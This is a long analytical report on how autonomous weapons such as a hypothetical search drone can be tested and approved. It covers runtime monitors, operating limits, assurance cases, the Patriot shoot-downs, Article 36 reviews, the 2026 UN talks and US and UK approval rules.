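Runtime assurance needs a monitor that measures how close the system is to a limit, a rule for when to take over, and a fallback that keeps the system safe afterwards. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to intervene. The wrapper can work with any algorithm that fits its interface, so engineers can replace a complicated route planner without redesigning the wrapper.

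This approach is well suited to keeping the drone inside the search square. Suppose the drone is flying straight at the edge at an airspeed of 30 m/s, with a 15 m/s wind behind it. If it turns by banking at 30°, it will travel about 300 metres further towards the edge before it starts to move away. Half a second of delay adds about 23 metres, and an error in its measured position might add 10. A monitor that orders the turn 350 metres from the edge keeps the drone inside, with a little over 10 metres to spare. The calculation needs only basic physics and a few measurements, and it holds whatever route the planner chooses.

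A simple rule that does not account for the drone's heading closes a strip 350 metres wide around the whole square, or 13.5% of the search area. A rule that accounts for heading and wind would recover most of that strip but would be harder to verify. With more variables, the boundary between safe and unsafe states becomes even harder to describe, and the Department calls defining it and checking it in real time a significant challenge.

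A minimum-altitude safeguard works in much the same way, except that a terrain map sets the limit and the fallback is to climb. Farrell and colleagues describe another suitable case, a monitor that checks the distance between an overhead robot and a person in a simulated warehouse. In the space-debris project, monitors also caught faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

All these monitors depend on accurate measurements. If an enemy's jamming shifts the drone's reported position by 500 metres, the drone can leave the square while the monitor still shows it inside. A second source of position, such as matching the camera image to a map, would help if the same jamming didn't affect it.

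The Department says that runtime assurance also permits more aggressive experiments during testing, because a reliable backup can recover the test vehicle if the new software misbehaves. It also suggests trying autonomous software on a series of stand-ins before installing it on the operational aircraft, starting with simulated aircraft, then small, cheap drones, and then complex fighter-type aircraft such as the X-62A VISTA.

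### When the monitor makes the same mistake

The Department says that runtime monitors can guard against decisions that break the rules of engagement. This is plausible for some rules, because a monitor can compare the aim point with a list of protected sites or count the weapons the drone has released. But to enforce a rule against attacking civilian vehicles, the monitor must recognise them, which is the task the drone itself may have got wrong.

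Engineers could add a second classifier that vetoes doubtful attacks. If the drone picks the wrong object in one mission in 1,000 and the second classifier catches 95% of those mistakes, the rate of wrong attacks falls to one in 20,000 missions. But the two classifiers may make the same mistakes, because the same glare on dust may affect both and they may have been trained on similar photographs. If the second one catches only 20% of the mistakes, the rate is still one in 1,250 missions.

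Using different kinds of sensors reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. A thermal camera might reject a cold decoy that looks like a tank, but it would not reject a milk tanker with a hot engine. To find out how much a second sensor helps, testers have to measure how often it is wrong when the first is wrong, rather than its average accuracy.

A monitor could also stop the attack whenever it detects an input unlike the training data. Leahy and colleagues consider current methods of this kind insufficient because they aren't designed to detect when a system's model no longer represents the world. Such a monitor might stop an attack over a harmless difference in an image, but miss that a familiar-looking lorry's use has changed since the morning.

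### Holding fire as a fallback

For the search drone, holding fire is usually the safest response to doubt, because it may let a tank escape but doesn't kill anyone in the wrong vehicle. Holding fire is riskier for a gun that defends a ship against missiles. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers the last 3 km in ten seconds, so there may be no time to overrule a monitor that blocks the gun. A monitor that stops 90% of wrong shots but also 10% of correct ones might be worth having on the drone, but on the ship it would keep the gun from firing at one incoming missile in ten.

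A drone that holds fire is also still in the air with a live warhead, and it has to land, crash or fly home, perhaps over friendly troops. If it has already released a missile, the only options may be to let the missile continue or steer it into ground nobody has checked.

In civilian systems, a fallback meant to be safe can also create new hazards. When Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions in San Francisco, stopping protected their passengers but blocked the road. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands. Its engineers had to analyse the dangers of that return flight too, because a collision could damage the mine and, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion.

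The right fallback can also change during a mission. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. The vehicle could brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop, but the monitor alone can't determine which is best. Software that makes this choice well has to account for the situation, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

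### Does a monitor reduce the evidence needed?

According to the Department, certification requires weaker evidence for a system with a validated runtime monitor, because testers need only show that the rest of the system operates within defined risk tolerances. For example, if the drone may leave the search square in no more than one mission in a million, then without a monitor, testers would need about 3 million missions without an exit to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

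With a monitor, they can divide the claim in two. They might first show that the planner tries to leave in fewer than one mission in ten, which takes 29 missions without an attempt. They would then need to show that the monitor and its fallback fail in fewer than one attempt in 100,000. That takes about 300,000 simulated attempts without a failure, or five minutes at 1,000 runs a second. The physics of a turn is simple enough for the simulator to be credible, and a proof could replace many of the runs. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million, although the combined confidence could be as low as 90%, since either result might be wrong.

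The multiplication is valid only if the simulated attempts resemble the real ones. If the planner tends to head for the edge in gales, when the turn also takes too much room, 300,000 attempts in moderate wind would underestimate how often the turn fails. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the monitor check the assumptions as well as the boundary. For example, it could send the drone home when the measured wind approaches 15 m/s.

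The division also makes updates easier. The Department recommends keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest, so that a change to other software needs less testing. The proof about the monitor would still hold if the route planner were replaced. Testers would still have to check how often the new planner triggers the fallback, because a drone that turns back on one mission in ten may be safe but is not very useful.

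For mistaken attacks, the second classifier reduces the testing needed by much less. If it catches only 20% of the drone's mistakes, the first classifier must choose a wrong object in fewer than one mission in 800,000 to keep mistaken attacks below one in a million missions. Showing that would take about 2.4 million missions with no mistakes, compared with 3 million if there were no second classifier. At ten missions a day, the testing would last more than 650 years.

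## Can limits on where and how a system is used make testing sufficient?

If engineers can't prove that a drone will choose its targets correctly, commanders can restrict the conditions in which it has to choose, which leaves fewer conditions to test. When the rules of use allow only one level of a factor, testers can test at that level alone.

Suppose the following rules fix 12 of the drone's 20 factors:

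| Rule | Factors it fixes | How the crew can check before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fly only around midday in clear, dry, dust-free air | Sun height, fog, dust, precipitation | Clock and weather reports |
| Search only bare ground without snow | Ground cover, snow | Recent satellite images |
| Keep friendly vehicles out and fly one drone at a time | Friendly vehicles, other friendly drones | Orders to their own side |
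| Launch only with a clean lens and working satellite navigation | Lens, jamming | Inspection and a test receiver |
| Search only where there are no civilians or ambulances | Civilian vehicles, similar-looking objects | Surveillance of the square |

The other eight factors, at four levels each, give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations instead of 1.1 trillion. A simulator doing 1,000 runs a second could try them all in 66 seconds, although a crew flying ten missions a day would still need 18 years.

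The rules reduce the number of tests of other kinds by much less. By the formula given earlier for covering arrays, 520 tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any three of the eight remaining factors, compared with 712 for all 20. Showing that the drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than one mission in 1,000 still takes 2,995 missions without a mistake. The rules make it easier to fly those missions in realistic conditions, but the enemy controls five of the eight factors: camouflage, decoys, how much of the tank is hidden, how long its engine has been off, and how many soldiers stand near it.

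### When a rule stops holding

Suppose each of the 12 factors stays at its permitted level throughout 99% of missions, independently of the others. All 12 then stay at their permitted levels in only 89% of missions (0.99¹²). If the drone attacks the wrong object once in 10,000 missions inside the limits and once in 20 outside them, it does so about once in 170 missions overall. About 98% of the mistaken attacks happen in the 11% of missions that the tests didn't represent.

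The checks in the table all take place before launch, but conditions can change during the 30-minute mission, so somebody or something has to notice when they do. A car at 60 km/h can drive from the edge of the square to the middle in five minutes, and a lens can get dirty at any time. A runtime monitor can enforce limits on things the drone measures easily, such as its position or the amount of light, but it can't reliably enforce a limit on civilian presence. A crew watching live video could call the drone back, but only while the radio link works.

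Testers can use simulation to find out which limits matter most when broken. Each of the 12 fixed factors has three other levels, so there are 36 ways to break one limit. Testing each of these with all 65,536 combinations of the factors that aren't fixed takes 2.4 million runs, or 39 minutes. Adding every way to break two limits brings the total to 41 million runs, or about 11.5 hours. If light snow makes little difference but dust causes many wrong attacks, commanders should focus on detecting dust.

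### What each kind of limit removes

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, proposes several such limits, each of which removes different variables. It suggests restricting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously. It also calls for a defined perimeter to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

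A limit on target type can remove variables that no sensor can measure. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends allowing attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. Limiting a drone to tanks removes the need to determine how a bus is being used at that moment, though the drone must still distinguish tanks from decoys. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would remove the need to recognise whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering.

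Limiting the area reduces the variety of terrain and the number of bystanders. If an average of 20 civilian vehicles are scattered at random over the 10 km by 10 km square, the chance that it contains none is about two in a billion. A square 2 km on each side has 1/25 of the area and an average of 0.8 vehicles, so the chance of finding none rises to 45%. Real traffic clusters on roads, so where the area is matters as much as its size. The crew can also inspect 4 square kilometres much more thoroughly than 100.

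A time limit reduces the number of possible sequences of events. The number of people near the target can follow about 5 trillion different minute-by-minute sequences in a 30-minute search, but only 26 in a three-minute one. The limit also makes it more likely that the crew's information is still correct when the drone attacks.

Limiting the drone to one attack removes the variables that the drone itself creates, such as smoke and fleeing drivers. Testers then need to study only its first choice of target, in a scene it hasn't yet disturbed.

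Keeping civilians out of the area removes the variables with the worst consequences, but it is the hardest limit to guarantee. Civilians may stay after a warning to leave, or come back for their animals. The limit may already be met at sea or in an empty desert, but in a village it depends on many people doing what the crew expects.

### Guns that defend ships

Close-in naval guns are probably the strongest example in favor of operating limits. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can search for incoming missiles, track them and fire without a separate human decision for each target. It has to be fast because a missile can cross its effective range of roughly 1.5 km in five seconds.

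The task imposes most of the limits. The gun protects a small area around one ship, and the crew can switch on its automatic mode when they expect an attack and switch it off afterwards. The later versions fire about 75 rounds a second from a magazine of 1,550, so they run out after about 20 seconds of firing.

The radar also measures how fast an object is moving and whether it is heading for the ship, which are the properties that make it dangerous. Hardly anything civilian flies a few metres above the sea at 300 m/s towards a warship. Navies can fire at target drones over a real sea, so their trials resemble combat much more closely than a trial of the search drone could.

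Accidents have still happened when other friendly forces were nearby. During an Iraqi missile attack in 1991, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of reflective material that confuse radar. The Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri* but killed no one. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. The crew ejected safely. In both cases the gun was doing the kind of task its designers intended, but a friendly ship or aircraft was in the line of fire, which a test of one gun against one missile would not have included.

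### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence missile system had human operators, a long record of trials and almost two decades of service when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. Patriot units nevertheless shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

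In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles, succeeding in all nine engagements. But coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, and the board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could cause a shoot-down.

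For example, an error rate of one in 500,000 would produce an average of two shoot-downs over one million observations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 1.5 million observations without an error. No exercise came close to that many, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably weren't.

The board identified three main shortcomings. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence units and aircraft didn't share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be largely on its own. Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This was a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators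 more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

A narrower limit on target type could have helped prevent the Tornado's loss. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted criteria that covered many such missiles from around the world. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, which was still in transit, and a fault probably prevented the Tornado from identifying itself as friendly.

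Human supervision didn't compensate for these problems, because the operators had little time and took most of their information from the system they were supervising. When a Patriot system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the operator sees only a symbol labelled as a missile. A supervisor who relies on the machine's classification can't be counted as an independent check on it.

### Damage before anyone can intervene

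Paul Scharre argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a low failure rate isn't enough to make a weapon's risk acceptable, and that evaluators must also consider how much damage it could do before a human can intervene. When a person approves each attack, that person may notice after one mistake that something is wrong. A fully autonomous weapon could repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type could do the same if they share the flaw.

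A weapon that fails less often can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose one drone carries a single missile and attacks the wrong object in one mission in 1,000, an average of 0.001 wrong attacks per mission. Another drone fails in only one mission in 10,000, but then makes 20 wrong attacks before anyone can stop it. Its average is 0.002, twice as high.

Limits on the number of attacks work even when nobody has foreseen the cause of a failure, which is a strong argument for them. Testers may never learn what share of tractors a drone would mistake for tanks, but if it carries one missile, they know it can hit at most one tractor per flight. It is also much easier to verify how many missiles a drone carries than how well it recognises tractors.

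The argument is limited because the number of attacks is only a rough measure of damage. A single attack on a crowded bus or a neutral country's aircraft can be catastrophic. The ability to intervene helps only if people understand what went wrong. In 2003, commanders had ten days after the first Patriot shoot-down but didn't prevent the second.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

International law already requires many states to ask where a new weapon may be used. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of its weapons.

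The phrase "some or all" makes operating limits a natural result of a review. Lawyers might conclude that the drone is lawful in an empty desert but not in a town, and approve it only for the desert. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, a state has to consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The reviewers therefore need to know the expected conditions and have test results from them. If the drone's trials all took place at midday over bare earth, lawyers have little basis for approving it at dusk over farmland.

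Each state conducts its own reviews. It doesn't have to publish them, and no international body checks them, so outsiders usually can't tell which limits the reviewers set or how much evidence they had.

It can also be unclear what the reviewers should examine. In September 2026 the UN expert group agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other components that together can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the components need not form a fixed machine. In a military network, the sensor that finds the target and the weapon that attacks it may change from one attack to the next. A network of ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight launchers allows 400 combinations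 of one sensor, one program and one launcher. Sari adds that equipment might need an Article 36 review merely because it could contribute to an attack, though it is unclear whether the states intended this.

According to a United Nations transcript of the group's meeting, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. An order to keep a person in the loop might therefore not be enough to take a weapon outside the description.

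### Should the limits be binding?

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. The convention's 128 member states make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The ICRC wants a new treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. The December 2025 draft would have addressed part of this concern by prohibiting the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. It also recommended that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

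Even this draft set no numerical limits on duration or area. A 30-minute search of 100 square kilometres and a week-long search of an entire province are both limited in duration and area. Testers would still have to work out which limits were narrow enough for their test evidence to be sufficient.

The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 was weaker than a draft from June. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compares the two. The final version dropped the ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, the restriction on the number of attacks, and the rule against changes to mission parameters. It also left out a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon operates.

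According to the magazine's account of the debate, the delegations disagreed partly about what prediction means. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use, because unexpected things often happen in battle. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability, but that systems still had to be predictable. A University of Nottingham representative offered a definition based on reliably anticipating a weapon's behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.

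That definition fits what testers can provide. Israel and Turkey are right that nobody can foresee every event in a battle, but a commander can often put bounds on the effects without foreseeing every event. A crew that sends a drone with one missile into an empty 2 km square doesn't know which tank the drone will hit, but it knows that the drone can make at most one attack and that the attack should fall inside the square. A crew that sends 50 drones across a populated province for a week knows much less about the possible effects.

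The United States had a different objection to the ban on unanticipated effects, arguing that it duplicated another provision requiring states to obey international law. Austria answered that the ban had long been in the draft and fully reflected existing law. If both are right, deleting it changed no state's obligations. But it left states with less shared guidance on what those obligations mean for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

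Russia considers existing law enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. In particular cases they could, since a drone that attacks one tank may endanger fewer people than an artillery barrage. But this depends on how the weapon performs in the conditions of use, so a state would need test results from those conditions to support the claim.

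Many other states wanted to go further. More than 70 accepted the group's draft text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged even the weakened September report a sufficient starting point in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

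On 21 November the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a proposal at about 2 am on the last night would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 am, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that its supporters will have to pursue it elsewhere.

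The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Each state still decides how tightly to limit an autonomous weapon and how much testing those limits require.

### Do narrow limits remove the point of autonomy?

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for situations in which they can't see the target area or communicate with the weapon. Requiring the crew to confirm first that the square contains no civilians seems to defeat that purpose. If the crew can see the square well enough to confirm this, they can probably see the tank too, and could aim an ordinary guided missile at it.

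Narrow limits also leave the weapon on the ground much of the time. If each of the 12 factors is at its permitted level 90% of the time, independently of the others, the crew can launch only 0.9¹², or 28%, of the time. The true share might be higher, because clear days also tend to be dry, but the enemy can lower it by moving only at dusk or parking near villages. A commander who is losing a battle may decide to launch outside the limits. Slightly wider limits can therefore be safer in practice if commanders will respect them.

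The objection is strong for the search drone but weak for the naval gun. A ship's crew wants the gun to react within seconds, not to explore unfamiliar places, so limiting it to a small area and a narrow target type barely reduces its usefulness. The same may be true of other weapons that defend a fixed position against fast incoming missiles. The search drone is useful largely because it can handle conditions nobody knew about at launch, and testers would like to exclude much of that uncertainty.

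Commanders could also start with narrow limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. For example, allowing all four levels of dust and sun height would raise the drone's 65,536 combinations to about 1 million, which would still take only 17 minutes to simulate. Testers could then check the new conditions, including the glare that dust and a low sun produce together, in real flights with the missile disabled. The limit on civilian presence is the hardest one to relax on the basis of tests, because testers can't reproduce a populated village under attack on a range.

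## How are systems approved when testing stays incomplete?

Even when a system's operating limits are narrow, someone has to decide whether the remaining gaps in the evidence are acceptable. Militaries base that decision on written arguments and formal reviews. Their rules are fairly precise about who must approve a weapon but much vaguer about how much evidence is enough.

### An assurance case for the drone

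An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides one main claim into supporting claims, each with its own evidence. A good case also includes the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and the findings that would defeat the claim. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases in its guidebook for testers.

Suppose the drone carries one missile, and its developers want approval to use it against armoured vehicles in empty desert, in a square 2 km on each side, at midday in clear weather. Their main claim is that it will attack the wrong object in fewer than one mission in 500. A small case might look like this:

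| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the limits, it attacks a wrong object in fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 | 2,995 flights with the missile disabled and no wrong choice | Enemy decoys and camouflage resemble those in the tests | A new type of decoy |
| Fewer than 1 mission in 50 goes outside the limits | 149 exercise missions without a breach | Crews behave in war as they do in exercises | A commander who is losing launches at dusk |
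| Outside the limits, it attacks a wrong object in fewer than 1 mission in 20 | 59 flights in bad conditions with no wrong choice | The flights included the worst conditions | Glare from dust and a low sun |
| It stays inside the square | A proof about its turn, and 300,000 simulated attempts to leave | Its position readings are accurate | Jamming that shifts its reported position |
| Somebody will notice if these claims stop being true | A plan to review recordings from every flight | The recordings reach the analysts | Nobody has time to watch them |

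The first three claims together support the main one. If 2% of missions go outside the limits, the overall rate of wrong attacks is at most:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00198

This is just under one in 500. Each of the three figures has 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three are correct could be as low as 85%.

About half of those wrong attacks would happen in the 2% of missions outside the limits. The main claim therefore depends as much on the 149 exercise missions as on the 2,995 flights. If crews broke the limits in one wartime mission in 20, the rate would rise to about one in 290 and the claim would fail.

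An assurance case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it. The drone's developers want their weapon approved, so they too have a reason to stop looking for problems once the table is full. An independent reviewer whose job is to fill in the last column would have a reason to keep looking.

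### Live tests, simulation and monitoring

The guidebook describes testing as a continuum from early simulation to tests after the military has accepted a system. It also recommends mixing live, virtual and constructive testing. In military usage, live tests involve real people and real equipment, virtual tests put real people in simulators, and constructive tests simulate both the people and the equipment.

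The drone's testers could fly the real aircraft over an empty range while a computer adds a simulated village to its camera images. The wind, the engine and the timing would be real, and testers could try a populated scene that they could never stage, without endangering anyone. But the flight can't reveal mistakes in how the simulator draws the villagers and the dust.

Monitoring after acceptance can catch changes that no earlier test included, such as a new decoy, but it is slow if analysts count only wrong attacks. Suppose a new decoy raises the rate of wrong attacks from one in 1,000 missions to one in 100. The chance that no wrong attack has happened is still 37% after 100 missions, and it takes 299 missions to fall below 5%. By then the drone will have made about three wrong attacks on average.

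Near misses can warn of a change earlier than mistaken attacks because they are more common. For example, analysts could count the harmless objects whose match scores fall between 0.70 and the drone's attack threshold of 0.80. If this normally happens in one mission in 20, they should expect about 15 cases in 300 missions. Thirty cases would be about four standard deviations above that, a clear sign of change even if the drone had not yet made a mistaken attack. Analysts can do this only if the drone records its scores and somebody checks what the objects were.

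### Certifying one task at a time

Task-based certification, another of the guidebook's methods, means approving a system for particular tasks instead of as a whole. Armed forces already certify people this way. A new pilot may fly alone before qualifying to refuel in mid-air or drop weapons.

The drone might first be certified to take off, navigate and land, and then to search the square and report what it finds while a person decides on every attack. Only the last certificate would allow it to attack on its own. The search-and-report stage would produce much of the evidence for that certificate, because analysts could check each object the drone would have attacked. A fleet flying 100 missions a day would complete 2,995 missions in a month, although missions on the same day are not fully independent.

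Separate certificates also make updates easier to manage. If engineers retrained the image classifier, the drone would lose its certificates for searching and attacking but could keep the one for landing, provided the new software didn't affect the landing controls.

The weakness is that a new task can change the conditions for the old ones. An enemy may ignore a drone that only watches. Once the drone starts to attack, enemy soldiers will hide vehicles, put out decoys and learn what it mistakes for a tank. A month of search-and-report missions would not reveal those reactions, so the drone would need closer supervision in its first weeks of attacks than its earlier record suggests.

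### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules for approving autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Neither this directive nor the version it replaced bans these weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the earlier version never used the phrase "human in the loop". Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

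The directive requires verification, validation and realistic trials, including trials against an enemy who adapts. These must show that the weapon works as expected, completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and either stops or prompts for instructions if it can't. Any change after operational testing requires further tests to check that safety features still work.

Under the directive, the standard of testing should match the possible consequences of an unintended attack. The directive sets no failure rate or number of trials. That is sensible, since a harbour-survey robot and an armed drone shouldn't have to meet the same threshold, but it leaves reviewers to set the threshold.

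Senior officials review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Exempt weapons include supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against fast attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

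The boundary of that last exemption is unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it may be choosing its own targets, although the operator selected the group. The example drone would clearly need a senior review if it were ordered to attack any armoured vehicle in the square. If it were ordered to attack "the tank company at the river", it might not need the review, even though its software would face nearly the same recognition problem.

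Some weapons stay semi-autonomous only because of how people use them. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, though an operator makes the final decision to attack. A commander could order a change to that practice, and the drones would then run without the operator they had during testing.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for not covering the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and called for transparent reviews and limits on waivers. Outsiders can't easily check how strictly the Department applies its own rules. Just Security interprets the policy to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Department has not directly said that it isn't deploying any.

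The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The Department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would reduce the risks of any revision that compressed testing.

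The memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing rather than telling the Department to test less, and it orders officials to draft standard methods. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, where the drone's assurance case is weakest.

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require the review process by law and specify testing criteria. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Department would have to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help with the monitoring described above.

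### The British approach

The UK has no equivalent directive for autonomous weapons. Its Ministry of Defence applies JSP 936, a general policy on "dependable AI", to all military AI, and senior officers in its main organisations are responsible for implementing it. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports their first results and calls this work "the start of a journey" towards making AI part of normal business.

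British defence procurement has also long used safety cases. The UK's main defence safety standard, 00-56, has defined a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". An approval based on a safety case therefore covers only the stated use.

In 2023, a House of Lords committee took evidence on AI in weapon systems from lawyers, engineers, military officers and campaigners. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to build human control into every stage from design to use. The government declined to adopt a definition.

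The American approach requires named officials to approve any weapon in the covered category, but this gives developers a reason to keep their products out of that category. The British policy is harder to avoid because it covers AI in general. But without a definition of autonomous weapons, Parliament can't easily ask how many the ministry has approved or what evidence supported each decision.

### How practice compares with the rules

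The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined American practice in two recent reports. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Department's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout. GAO also reviewed documents from eight weapons programmes and visited three military test organisations.

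GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgent purchases. The policies for most other weapons, which account for most of the spending, largely left them out, as did the documents of the selected programmes. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The audit covered weapons in general, so it doesn't show how well the Department tests autonomy, but it is relevant to the autonomy guidebook. GAO concentrated on policies because test guidance is generally optional. The guidebook is guidance, so a programme manager can ignore its advice on assurance cases or task-based certification without breaking a rule.

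The second report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in October 2026 and looked at the Department's "Responsible AI" programme. The Department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including tools for identifying targets:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
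|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| The official didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project in use | 3 |

Ten selected projects can't support an estimate for all 378. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Identifying a risk can be a sign of careful work, so the first answer doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. The third answer is more worrying, because an approval that depends on monitoring is unsound if nobody does the monitoring.

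The division that supports this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news article on the GAO report, adds that the programme's coordinating council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended giving the council clearer roles and regular meetings, and addressing the staff shortage. The Department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

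The Department has also weakened its main independent check on realistic testing. By law, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve plans for operational tests of major weapons programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut civilian staff and drop any work that the law didn't require or that duplicated other work. The order left it with 46 people, about half as many as before. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft, however, would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

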